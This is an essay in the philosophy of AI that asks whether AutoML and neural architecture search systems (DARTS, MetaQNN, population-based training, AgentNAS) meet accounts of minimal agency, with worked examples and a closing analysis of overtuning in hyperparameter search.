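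Each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$, which sets its share $p_o$ of the blend. All these numbers start at zero, so the shares start equal. Because the output changes smoothly with these numbers, the program can calculate how a slight change in each would affect the validation loss and adjust them all together. It alternates between improving the shares on validation data and the ordinary weights on training data. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) notes that this blended network is a case of weight sharing.

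Take a cell with one input, one output and two candidate operations between them. Operation A doubles its input, and operation B passes it on unchanged. (Many real candidates have weights of their own, which this example leaves out.) For an input of 1, the cell's output is $2p_A + p_B$, which equals $1 + p_A$. If the correct validation answer is 1.8, the loss is $(0.8-p_A)^2$, and with a step size of 1 the search goes like this:

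| Stage | $\alpha_A$ | $\alpha_B$ | Share of A | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| After one step | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 0.05 |
| End of search | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Final design | – | – | 1 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

The design appears only in the last row, when the program keeps the operation with the largest share and deletes the other. This design fits the validation example less well than the blend, which fitted it perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method. In their image cells, the program also keeps only the two strongest connections into each node, then trains the finished network from scratch with new weights.

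No option is chosen over another in a DARTS run until that last step. Before then, gradient descent gradually adjusts the options' shares, and the final choice is made by comparing stored numbers, without using the validation data again. Liu and colleagues also added an ordinary selection step, in which they ran the search four times and kept the cell that performed best after a short training run.

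Liu and colleagues' best cell had an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 after four days of search on one graphics processor. The later version of Zoph and Le's controller took 2,000 processor-days to reach 2.65%. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the shares and the weights together on all the data, the error rose to at least 3.56%, which supports keeping the two levels of the problem separate.

### How much the search adds

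In the same experiments, random search reached 3.29%, and Liu and colleagues said this competitive result showed how much the design of the search space matters. But their random search chose from only 24 image networks and 8 text networks. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same computing budget as DARTS, in the same search spaces. One version stopped poor candidates early, which let it try more than 700 image networks and 300 text networks, while the other used shared weights. The text task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard body of English text, and was scored by perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

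| Method | CIFAR-10, mean error | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search as Liu and colleagues ran it | 3.29% | 59.4 |

Random search with shared weights nearly matched DARTS on images and slightly beat it on text. With the search settings that DARTS used, random search produced image networks with an average error of 3.45% over four trials, against 2.94% for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar closed the gap by changing settings such as the size of the shared network. Results varied about as much between runs of one method as between methods. A second run on text gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5, and errors in six runs on images ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%.

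Yu and colleagues compared search methods with random sampling, a baseline that is easier to beat than random search. As *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains, random sampling draws only one network, so on average it performs like the average network in the space. Yu and colleagues ran each search method ten times and compared the results with ten randomly sampled networks trained in the same way. Besides ENAS and DARTS, they tested NAO, which uses a model that predicts how well a network will perform.

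On text, the random networks had a mean perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On images, the random networks were 96.5% accurate, DARTS 96.6%, ENAS 96.8% and NAO 96.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperformed random sampling. That conclusion is too harsh for images, because their own statistical tests favour ENAS and NAO, and NAO's average was higher than the best of the ten random networks, although both methods beat the random average by less than half a percentage point.

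Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the networks found by the search were worse on average than random ones from the same space. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, which all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Replacing the candidate operations with a deliberately poor set lowered the scores by only 0.18 percentage points, while better training techniques raised them by more than three.

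When nearly every network in a space is good, the people who defined the space have done most of the design. In the DARTS space, they chose the general layout of a cell, the list of operations, and how to stack the cells and train the resulting network. The choices left to the search made little difference. This does not hold for every search. Real and colleagues' evolutionary search beat random search, as did Zoph and Le's controller in their own test on text. Yu and colleagues found that search methods clearly beat random sampling on images when the methods ran without weight sharing.

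### When a language model draws up the space

People no longer have to draw up the space themselves. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, gave that job to a large language model in a system called AgentNAS. It works in three phases:

1. The language model proposes up to eight networks at a time, together with settings for training them, and writes their code. The program trains each one briefly and reports the scores. The model summarises what worked and what failed, then proposes more, for up to 160 trials. The best network becomes the seed.
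2. The model turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. The scaffold and its alternatives form the search space.
3. Real and colleagues' evolutionary algorithm searches this space for the best combination, again for up to 160 trials.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, from classifying sounds to predicting fluid flow. For seven of them, they gave the model a placeholder name and the data format. The model could also inspect the data, but it recognised the subject of only one task, chess. The full system beat the best published result on 11 tasks, including some for which specialists had built networks, and the seed alone did so on 10.

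Most of these figures come from a single run. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, the evolutionary phase significantly improved results on three. On one of these, which used images projected onto a sphere, the mean error fell from 47.4% to 45.2%. On the other three tasks, the mean result got slightly worse.

Other tests separate the effect of the space from that of the search algorithm. In the model's spaces, evolution and random search each performed better on three of six tasks. On a task with tiled photographs, 160 trials of random search in the model's space reached an error of 11.28%. In einspace, a much broader space that researchers defined with a grammar, 1,000 trials of random search got no lower than 69.10%. Random search therefore works well only in a space that a person or a model has already filled with good networks.

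The search could also fail to help when the language model wrote poor alternatives. For the fluid-flow task, one model's alternatives all kept the seed's central operation, so no combination of them could change it. A weaker model, Qwen3.6, wrote defective alternatives, and on five of six tasks the evolutionary phase made its seed worse.

In AgentNAS, a language model does most of the designing that people used to do, and the search algorithm does much less of it. People still chose the tasks, scores, budgets and scheme of slots. The model also learned about architectures from papers that people wrote, as every engineer in the field did.

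### From design to agency

The fact that architecture search designs networks does not show that it is an agent. Natural selection produced the eye, whose parts are well suited to forming an image, without anyone planning it. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. If this counts as design, then design does not require an agent. Someone could define design more narrowly, as requiring an aim, but then saying that the software designs networks already assumes the agency it was supposed to prove.

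Random sampling also poses a problem for inferring agency from the quality of the networks a system produces. In the DARTS search space, a random number generator produces networks that are about 97% accurate, although it has no preferences and does not learn. Anyone who makes this inference must either call the generator an agent or credit whoever designed the search space.

A defender of the argument can reply that natural selection has no representation of its target. Biologists calculate fitness, but natural selection happens without anything in nature calculating it. A search program stores a score for each network and uses it. This difference is real, and it applies even to Real and colleagues' program, which resembles a pigeon breeder more than nature because it picks the parents by a standard, though it cannot steer the mutations.

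But a stored score is a limited representation. Real and colleagues' program has no estimate for a network it has not trained, so it can identify a bad mutation only by training the resulting network. DARTS calculates how a slight change in the shares would affect the loss, but not what will happen when it deletes all but the strongest operations. NAO represents much more, because its predictor estimates the performance of networks the program has never trained, and those estimates guide the search. The language model in AgentNAS bases its next proposals on its written summaries of what worked.

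NAO would therefore probably meet Davoody Beni's condition for agency, the ability to model how one's possible actions would turn out, for the same reason that a Bayesian optimiser does. The evolutionary search would not meet it. Yet in Yu and colleagues' text experiment, NAO did worse than random sampling, while evolution produced AmoebaNet-A, an image classifier that set a record in 2018. The quality of a network is thus poor evidence that an agent designed it.

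## Whether the system learns to use the effects of its own choices

A better clue to agency than the quality of a network may lie in how the system came to make its choices. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and related papers, held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can establish this kind of control. Butlin, whose *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* starts from this account, lists the conditions under which an output counts as an action:

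1. Some type of internal state, R, is correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a type of output, B, when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird enters a certain visual state whenever a red pellet is in view. It pecks at a few pellets, they taste good, and soon the visual state reliably leads to pecking. The link formed because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If it had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

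On this account, a thermostat does not act, because its manufacturer built the link between its reading and the heating. Dretske's own example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. This change is not an action either, because the plant did not learn it.

### Butlin's amendment

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each picture in training, it gave every category a probability, and the training algorithm adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. In the trained network, a certain pattern of activity occurs with pictures of pandas and produces the label "panda". Training preserved the pattern's link to the label because the pattern occurs with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it pursues no goal and hardly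 anyone would call it an agent.

Butlin's remedy is to require that an agent learn to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs. This learning must be sensitive to how outputs change later inputs, and so to the reward available later. An output can then be worth producing because it makes later reward possible, even if it earns none at the time.

Reinforcement learning systems can meet this requirement in several ways. Q-learning passes credit for a reward back to the choices that led to it. R-Max learns a table of where each action leads and calculates several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control just averages the total reward that followed each choice, without representing where the choice led, and Butlin counts that as well. He excludes four other kinds of system:

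| System | Why Butlin excludes it |
|---|---|
| Image classifier | Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next |
| Planner with a model supplied by its programmer | It works out a good sequence of actions but has learned nothing |
| System for a bandit problem | Its choices do not change the situation in which it chooses next |
| Beam search in translation | It compares unfinished sentences, but does not select the final one for its effect on later inputs |

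The exclusion of bandit systems matters most for AutoML. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the reward depends only on the current choice. In a Markov decision process, each choice also affects the next state:

$$\text{bandit: } r_t \sim P(r \mid a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{decision process: } r_t \sim P(r \mid s_t,a_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the choice at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward, and $s_t$ is the state in which the system makes the choice. Playing one slot machine does not change the odds on another, but moving a chess piece changes every later position in the game.

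### Trials as pulls on a slot machine

Ordinary hyperparameter optimisation looks like a bandit problem. Each trial starts training from scratch, so a given configuration has the same expected validation loss whether the optimiser tries it first or fortieth. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes Hyperband as a method that treats the choice of hyperparameters as a bandit problem with many arms. An ordinary optimiser is therefore not an agent on Butlin's test, however good its predictions are.

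One could reply that a trial does change something, namely the record of results and the budget that remains. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead* (2019) makes this precise by treating the record itself as the state. If $D_k$ is the data available at stage $k$ and $x_{k+1}$ is the next configuration, a look-ahead optimiser maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha^{k-1}\,r_k(D_k,x_{k+1}) + \alpha^{N}\,r_{N+1}(D_{N+1})\right]$$

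where $r_k$ is the reward at stage $k$, $\alpha$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of stages. The last term is the value of the data at the end.

Planning more than one trial ahead can change which configuration an optimiser tries first, as an invented example shows. Two trials remain and the best loss so far is 0.30. One of four configurations has a loss of 0.20 and the other three have 0.40, but the results so far don't show which is the good one. A fifth configuration, P, is certain to have a loss above 0.30, but measuring that loss would identify the good one. For the next trial alone, P has an expected improvement of zero and each of the four has an expected improvement of 0.025. An optimiser that plans one trial at a time therefore tries two of the four and finds the good one half the time, for an average gain of 0.05. An optimiser that plans both trials together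 tries P first and then the good configuration, and always gains 0.10.

Most Bayesian optimisers don't learn to use the effects of their own choices. *Nonmyopic Gaussian Process Optimization with Macro-Actions* (2020) describes conventional Bayesian optimisation as greedy with respect to its budget, and says some look-ahead methods have been practical for at most five observations ahead, usually far fewer than the budget allows.

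The look-ahead optimiser is harder to exclude. It trains P only for the sake of the next trial, which is a very clear case of instrumental value. It also differs from the planner in Butlin's list because it predicts scores with a surrogate model fitted to its own trials, much as R-Max calculates ahead with tables it has learned.

The look-ahead optimiser meets the wording of Butlin's test, because his definition concerns later inputs rather than changes in the world, and P's score is an input on which the next choice depends. It does not satisfy the reason he gives for excluding bandits, however. A defender of Butlin can point out that P changes nothing outside the optimiser, and that the four configurations are as good or as bad as they were before. The shrinking budget does little to answer this objection, because if the engineer allows a fixed number of trials, the remainder falls by one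 whatever the optimiser chooses. It would matter if some trials used more of the budget than others. The ordinary optimiser fails on both the wording and the reason, because it treats each trial as the last.

### Choosing a network layer by layer

*Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) describes MetaQNN, a system that uses Q-learning to choose the layers of an image network one at a time. The state briefly describes the latest layer by its type, its depth in the network, and the rough size of the image at that point. The actions are to add one of the permitted layers or to stop. Once the system stops, the program trains the network for 20 epochs, and the network's validation accuracy is the reward.

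For every state $s$ and action $a$, MetaQNN stores a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the accuracy it can reach if it makes the best choices from there on. After each action, it moves that value a little towards the best value available in the next state, $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the learning rate for Q-learning, and future rewards are not discounted. The reward $r$ is zero until the network is complete, at which point the network's accuracy replaces the next state's value.

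Suppose that a network needs two choices, that their values start at 0.50 and 0.60, and that the finished network has an accuracy of 0.90. With a learning rate of 0.1, and working from the first choice to the last, the values change like this:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After one pass | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| After two passes | 0.522 | 0.657 |

Only the second choice's value is compared with the accuracy itself. On the first pass, the first choice's value moves a tenth of the way from 0.50 to 0.60. On the second, it moves a tenth of the way from 0.51 to 0.63, so it gains from the accuracy only because the value of the choice it led to has risen. Baker and colleagues instead work backwards from the last layer, so the accuracy affects the first choice's value on the first pass and would raise it to 0.513. They use a learning rate of 0.01, start every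 value at 0.5, and repeat the update on 100 stored networks after each new one.

MetaQNN chose the layers of its first 1,500 networks at random. Over the next 1,200 it relied more and more on the stored values, until it made only one choice in ten at random. On photographs of house numbers, the average accuracy of its networks rose from 52.25% in the random phase to 88.02% at the end. Its best network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 6.92%, compared with 7.25% for the best human-designed networks in the comparison that used the same kinds of layer.

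MetaQNN appears to pass Butlin's test. It learns to choose an early layer based on the accuracy that later layers can reach, and *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* also treats the search algorithm as an agent whose decisions modify a state. Butlin also holds that a learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its outputs. On that view, none of the choices that produced the first 1,500 networks would be actions, but most of those that produced the last 150 would be. Zoph and Le's controller, which credits every choice with the final reward, would probably pass too, for the same reason Monte Carlo control does.

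Elsken, Metzen and Hutter take a different view in their 2018 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*. They point out that in such searches the system observes no external state and receives no reward until the last choice, so it does not interact with an environment along the way. They find it more natural to treat the whole network as a single action in a bandit problem. MetaQNN would then resemble beam search, which also extends partial outputs before committing to a final one.

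Even the uncertainty in MetaQNN's environment comes from how MetaQNN records the size of the image. It uses only broad bins, so the same action in the same recorded state can lead to two different states. For example, widths of 18 and 14 fall in the same bin, but a pooling layer that halves 18 to 9 leaves the bin unchanged, while one that halves 14 to 7 changes it.

But the argument for treating the network as one action applies too widely. A learner in a maze whose walls never move could also choose its whole route at the entrance, and it would still have learned to use the effects of its turns. The comparison with beam search is not very close either, because beam search relies on probabilities from training in which outputs had no effect on later inputs, whereas MetaQNN's values come from what followed each of its choices. In his remarks on text generators, Butlin even seems to accept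 that a system's own words can count as changed input. He objects that the generators lack training on such sequences, but MetaQNN has that training.

The remaining dispute is about where the system's boundary lies, as in Abel and colleagues' thermostat example. A maze lies outside the learner, while a half-built network is a description inside the same program. If the system is only the table of values and the rule that updates it, the half-built network is part of its environment, and MetaQNN passes. If the system is the whole program, it outputs complete networks and gets back one score for each, which is a bandit problem, so it fails. I would not put much weight on a verdict that depends on where the boundary is drawn, but Butlin's wording favours a pass.

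The same survey describes a system by Cai and colleagues that leaves less room for this dispute. Its state is a partly trained network. Each action enlarges or alters that network without changing what it computes, and the program then trains it further before the next choice. Each state therefore depends on the results of real training.

### Changing the settings while a model trains

Other systems keep the structure fixed and change the hyperparameters during training. Each change has a lasting effect, because it alters the weights from which training continues.

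Population-based training does this with many copies of a model at once. In Jaderberg and colleagues' version for reinforcement learning, 10 to 80 copies train in parallel, each with its own settings. At intervals, the program ranks them by recent score. It replaces the weights and settings of each copy in the bottom 20% with those of a random copy in the top 20%, multiplies each new setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, and resumes training.

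Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy problem. Two workers try to maximise $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, starting with both numbers at 0.9. One worker's settings let it shrink only $\theta_0$, and the other's only $\theta_1$. Alone, each gets stuck at about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the other's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, the pair reach the maximum of 1.2, because each builds on the other's progress. In a more realistic test on 15 levels of the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, a population of 40 workers reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search with the same number of workers.

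Population-based training therefore faces a decision process, but its selection rule largely ignores this. It compares scores at the end of each interval, without estimating what a setting will make possible later. For example, good schedules usually keep the learning rate high for much of the run, but lowering it gives an immediate boost, so the copies that lower it early win the comparison. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Schedules found by population-based training reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

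Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that population-based training can fall behind random search over long runs. They also showed that a population can improve results without tuning any settings, because copying spreads the luckiest runs. A better final score is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned anything about its settings.

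Dalibard and Jaderberg's own variant, FIRE PBT, comes closer to passing Butlin's test. It divides the population into groups and scores the weights in one group by how fast they improve when a separate worker trains them with the settings of the next group. A high learning rate can then survive because of the progress it allows later. FIRE PBT reached 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. Doulazmi and colleagues let some groups train up to 50 times longer between comparisons instead of estimating later progress. In both variants, selection favours settings partly for their later effects, but neither learns a rule for which setting to use in which state.

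Dynamic algorithm configuration aims to learn such a rule. *DACBench* (2021) writes it as a policy $\pi: S \to \Lambda$, which maps the state of the training run to a setting. The state might include recent changes in the loss. A reinforcement learner often finds the policy. It controls the algorithm through many complete runs during a separate learning phase, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes.

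In an invented example, a training run that starts with a high learning rate has 60% accuracy at the halfway point, and one that starts with a low rate has 65%. Both use the low rate for the second half, and the run that started high finishes at 76%, while the other finishes at 72%. Population-based training that compares copies at the halfway point discards the high rate. A Q-learner that goes through many such runs comes to value the first choice by its final results and so learns to start high.

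Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, require the learned policy to carry experience from one run to another, and exclude population-based training because it starts afresh each time. They report that in AI planning, a learned policy that switched between search heuristics during a run could do better than even a perfect selector that picks one heuristic for each problem in advance.

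By Butlin's test, a controller that learned its policy by reinforcement is the clearest case of an agent in classical AutoML. Its choices change a training process outside it, it receives the results before its next choice, and it learns from how whole runs turn out. Engineers usually freeze the policy before using it, but Butlin says that a frozen system is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Such a controller may do no more than adjust a learning rate, however, since *Multi-agent Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022) notes that current methods struggle to control several types of hyperparameter at once.

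### Objections to the learning requirement

Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why the link between an internal state and an output has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same link. Butlin first answers that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, but admits that this answer is unsatisfying. He adds that an agent should have some independence from its designer's knowledge, then accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument.

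Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, tries to explain why agency requires learning. He argues that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and it can come to own that mechanism only by learning. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move. The program has to learn how the arrows relate to the moves, and as it does, control passes gradually from the designers to the program. By this reasoning, a controller at least partly owns a policy it has learned, but not a schedule that an engineer wrote by hand. But the designers also wrote the learning rule and chose the reward, so it isn't obvious why only the part that the program learned should settle who is in control.

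*DACBench* allows a policy to be learned by reinforcement, learned by supervised learning or written by hand by an engineer. Two controllers could set exactly the same learning rate in every possible state, even though one was trained by reinforcement and the other was trained to copy it from examples. Butlin would count only the first as an agent. He likewise accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent straight away.

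Treating the two controllers differently is less strange if the question is why each lowers the learning rate at a given point. The first does so because lowering it at that point led to better results in earlier runs, and the second because the examples it learned from lowered it there. But knowing this difference in history doesn't help predict what either controller will do next.

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider a similar objection, that someone could build an ability directly into a brain or a program. They reply that practice is still essential to the abilities of living things, which fade without it, as a second language does. That reply does not apply to a frozen controller, because its policy is stored in a file and will work as well after ten years of disuse as on the first day.

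Excluding planners is even harder to justify. Suppose a programmer gives a planner an accurate model of a training run, and the planner calculates that a high learning rate now will allow a better result twenty steps later. It chooses the high rate for its later effects at least as clearly as a system that uses a table of Q-values does. Butlin rejects accounts of agency based on reasoning in the moment because they cannot separate AlexNet from a Q-learning system that plays video games, since neither reasons much before producing an output. This shows that reasoning in the moment is not necessary for agency, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. If it is, a look-ahead optimiser has a stronger claim to agency than MetaQNN, regardless of what either has learned.

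## Whose goal the system pursues

A controller may learn to start training with a high learning rate because this improves the final accuracy, but an engineer decided that accuracy mattered. This is a problem for the claim that such a system is a minimal agent, since Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to follow a norm of its own. Whether an AutoML system could have such a norm depends on what makes a goal one's own. It also depends on what the search pursues, because a search can improve its score without producing a better model.

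### How an objective gets into the system

In classical AutoML, the optimiser chooses only the configurations. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the optimiser's problem with the metric, the data-splitting method and the budget as fixed inputs, which people have to pick.

These choices can change which model the search returns. Suppose a hospital wants a model to detect a disease that 10 of its 1,000 patients have. A model that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. A model that finds eight of the ten cases and raises 30 false alarms is 96.8% accurate, so a search for accuracy returns the first model, even though it detects no cases. The split between training and validation data matters too. If scans of the same patient appear in both sets, the search will favour models that recognise individual patients.

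An engineer with several aims often combines them into one weighted score. Suppose model A has an error of 4% and takes 80 milliseconds per prediction, while model B has an error of 5% and takes 20 milliseconds. If the engineer counts each millisecond as 0.01 percentage points of error, A scores 4.8 and B scores 5.2, so the search returns A, which has the lower score. If she counts it as 0.02 points, A scores 5.6 and B scores 5.4, so the search returns B. The right weight depends on how much she minds waiting, so more data won't determine it.

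### Functions, tools and goals

A heart has the function of pumping blood. It can do this badly, but nobody supposes that it wants the blood to circulate. A hammer serves the goal of whoever is using it. A carpenter who wants a shed has a goal of her own. She picks up the hammer because of that goal, uses screws if she runs out of nails, and may give up the shed if it would block her neighbour's light.

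Parts of an AutoML system clearly have functions. The surrogate model in a Bayesian optimiser is there to predict losses, much as the heart is there to pump blood. The whole optimiser serves its user's goal, and the same program can tune a spam filter or a tumour detector. The dispute is over whether it could also have a goal of its own, as a carpenter does.

A system that serves somebody else can still be an agent, just as a lawyer is an agent when she acts for her client. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) discusses the view that machines act autonomously but only on behalf of people and organisations, so that their agency is parasitic on human agency. Wong replies that such a machine would still be acting, and that philosophers would still have to explain how.

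### What could make a goal the system's own

Barandiaran and colleagues take the strict view that an agent's norms must come from its own organisation, as a cell's norms come from what it needs to stay alive. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, likewise say agency is widely understood to involve "self-generated goals", and they want to separate a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it.

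Population-based training looks like a possible exception, because the program overwrites the copies of a model that score worst, so a copy that trains well helps to preserve itself. But the engineer imposed that threat, and without it the copy would survive as a file on a disk whatever it did. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that purpose enters where a thing's continued existence is not a matter of "mere inertial persistence". A cell meets that condition because it dies if it stops working, but an optimiser does not, since it can stop and start again a year later.

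Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that some AI systems have minimal agency, but holds that their goals belong to the people who research, design and approve them. Her example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn which messages are warning signs, but its designers decided that it should encourage people to seek help. Popa allows that a system can set its own goals, but only as sub-goals of the one it was built for. A look-ahead optimiser has such a sub-goal when it tries a poor configuration to gain information.

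Popa uses the informal description with which Barandiaran and colleagues begin, in which an agent acts "according to a certain goal or norm". Their final condition requires the system to generate or sustain the norm itself, and by that standard the systems she describes would not be agents. Her reason for wanting the looser notion is practical, since she thinks it misleading to class a learning system with a hammer. A hammer's shape makes its use obvious, whereas the steps by which a learning system reaches its output are long and partly unintelligible.

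Popa's claim about ownership is harder to defend, because it seems to assume that a goal can belong to only one party. If a drug company hires a chemist to find a painkiller, she pursues the company's goal, and it may well become hers too. Sheepdogs are a closer parallel to designed systems, because farmers bred them to herd. Yet when a young collie rounds up children in a city park, it would be odd to say the goal is the farmers' and not the dog's. Popa could reply that the collie has other goals that no breeder gave it, such as staying alive, and that an optimiser has no such goals.

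A more permissive view is that a history of learning or selection is enough to give a system its own goal. Hearts are for pumping because pumping kept earlier animals alive. A controller trained by reinforcement learning lowers the learning rate because doing so raised accuracy in earlier runs, so the purpose of the choice is higher accuracy, even though an engineer picked accuracy as the reward. This view fits well with Butlin's emphasis on how a system came to produce its outputs. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would not qualify, because a programmer coded it to favour low losses. But a heart has the right kind of history too, and it has only a function. A goal must require something more, perhaps the ability to find another means when the usual one fails.

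Defenders of artificial agency can also point out that human goals come from outside. People evolved to feel hunger, and they get many of their other goals from parents, schools and employers. Barandiaran and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that an individual may internalise social norms that originate outside her, but add that her success or failure has some effect on her. Someone who breaks her community's norms may lose her standing in it, whereas a poor validation loss does not harm the optimiser.

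A better answer to the point about origins is that whose goal it is depends on whether the system can revise or drop it. A student who takes up medicine to please her parents can come to doubt the choice and leave. Even the optimisers that revise their own search rules judge every revision by the same objective, and nothing in the loop could count against the objective itself. People have many goals and can judge one by the others. This is a reply to the objection that no rational agent would drop its final goal, since doing so would be a mistake by that goal's standard. Even an optimiser with two weighted aims adds them up before it compares anything, so it can't use one to question the weight of the other.

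This test is too strict for minimal agency, because a bacterium cannot decide to stop pursuing food. But the bacterium at least has a stake in finding it. A classical AutoML system has no stake in its objective and cannot revise it, so it fails both tests.

In practice, people revise the goal. Marius Lindauer, an AutoML researcher at Leibniz University Hannover, expects AI agents and AutoML together to help find new architectures and learning methods. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Automated learning as the driving force behind agentic AI systems*, he says that developers and subject experts must still decide what to develop, why, and how it can help people. His example is fairness, which has many mathematical definitions, so somebody has to decide whether a system should treat groups equally or focus on fairness to individuals. His claim is about who should decide, so it doesn't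 show that software couldn't. In classical AutoML, though, people do make these decisions.

### What the search improves

The engineer wants a low error on new data, but the search works from validation scores, which are partly luck. Suppose that 100 configurations all have a true accuracy of 0.90, and that each validation score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. (A validation set of 900 examples gives about that much, since $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 900} = 0.01$.) If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so

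$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx 0.90 + 2.5 \times 0.01 = 0.925$$

The search seems to have gained 2.5 percentage points, but the configuration it returns is no better than one picked at random. The apparent gain would be about 1.5 points with 10 configurations and about 3.2 with 1,000, so a longer search looks more successful even when all the configurations are equally good. In practice, gains from luck are usually smaller than this, because configurations tested on the same validation examples share some of their error, which moves all the scores together and doesn't favor any one configuration.

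Schneider and colleagues call the difference between the winner's true error and its validation error meta-overfitting. In the example it does no harm, because all the configurations are equally good. They use "overtuning" for cases in which the search had a better configuration in the lead and replaced it with a worse one that happened to score well. Here is an invented case with three trials:

| Trial | Validation error | True error |
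|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 9.6% |

The search returns the third configuration, whose true error is 0.4 points higher than the second's. To compare runs, Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the most the search could have gained over its starting point, here 0.8 points. The result, 0.5, means that the search lost half of that possible gain. A value above 1, which they call severe, means that the engineer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

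Schneider and colleagues looked for overtuning in seven large collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation scores and performance on separate test data. All the runs used random search or could be used to simulate it. They left out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because dividing by so small a gain gives unstable values. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress, and 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

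A closer analysis of the causes used 14,400 runs of random search, each with 500 configurations, on ten two-class datasets. More trials made overtuning more likely, although the effect levelled off. By the study's estimates, having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning almost in half, and repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits, cut them by almost 40% compared with a single split.

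A more capable optimiser does not necessarily make overtuning worse, even though it is better at finding high scores. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials. Both Bayesian optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, they lost about a quarter less of their progress. HEBO also tended to find configurations that did better on new data. A possible reason is that the surrogate smooths out some of the noise in the scores, so a lucky result has less influence on the search.

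### A goal of its own or a badly stated instruction

The engineer wants a good model, but she instructs the search to minimise a particular estimate. In overtuning, the search follows that instruction exactly, even though lowering the estimate no longer improves the model. This does not show that the search has a goal of its own, just as taking someone to the wrong Newcastle does not show that a satnav wants to go there.

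Popa analyses a similar case, in which a Mars rover learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. She says the rover has defeated the purpose for which people built it, and the remedy is a better design. Engineers also remedy overtuning by changing the design. They can collect more data, repeat the cross-validation, pick the winner by the surrogate's prediction instead of the raw score, or use a rule that stops the search early. One such rule compares the surrogate's predictions with an estimate of the noise in cross-validation. This is the closest a classical optimiser comes to checking whether its score is still informative, but a programmer wrote the check, and Schneider and colleagues found that it reduced overtuning only a little.

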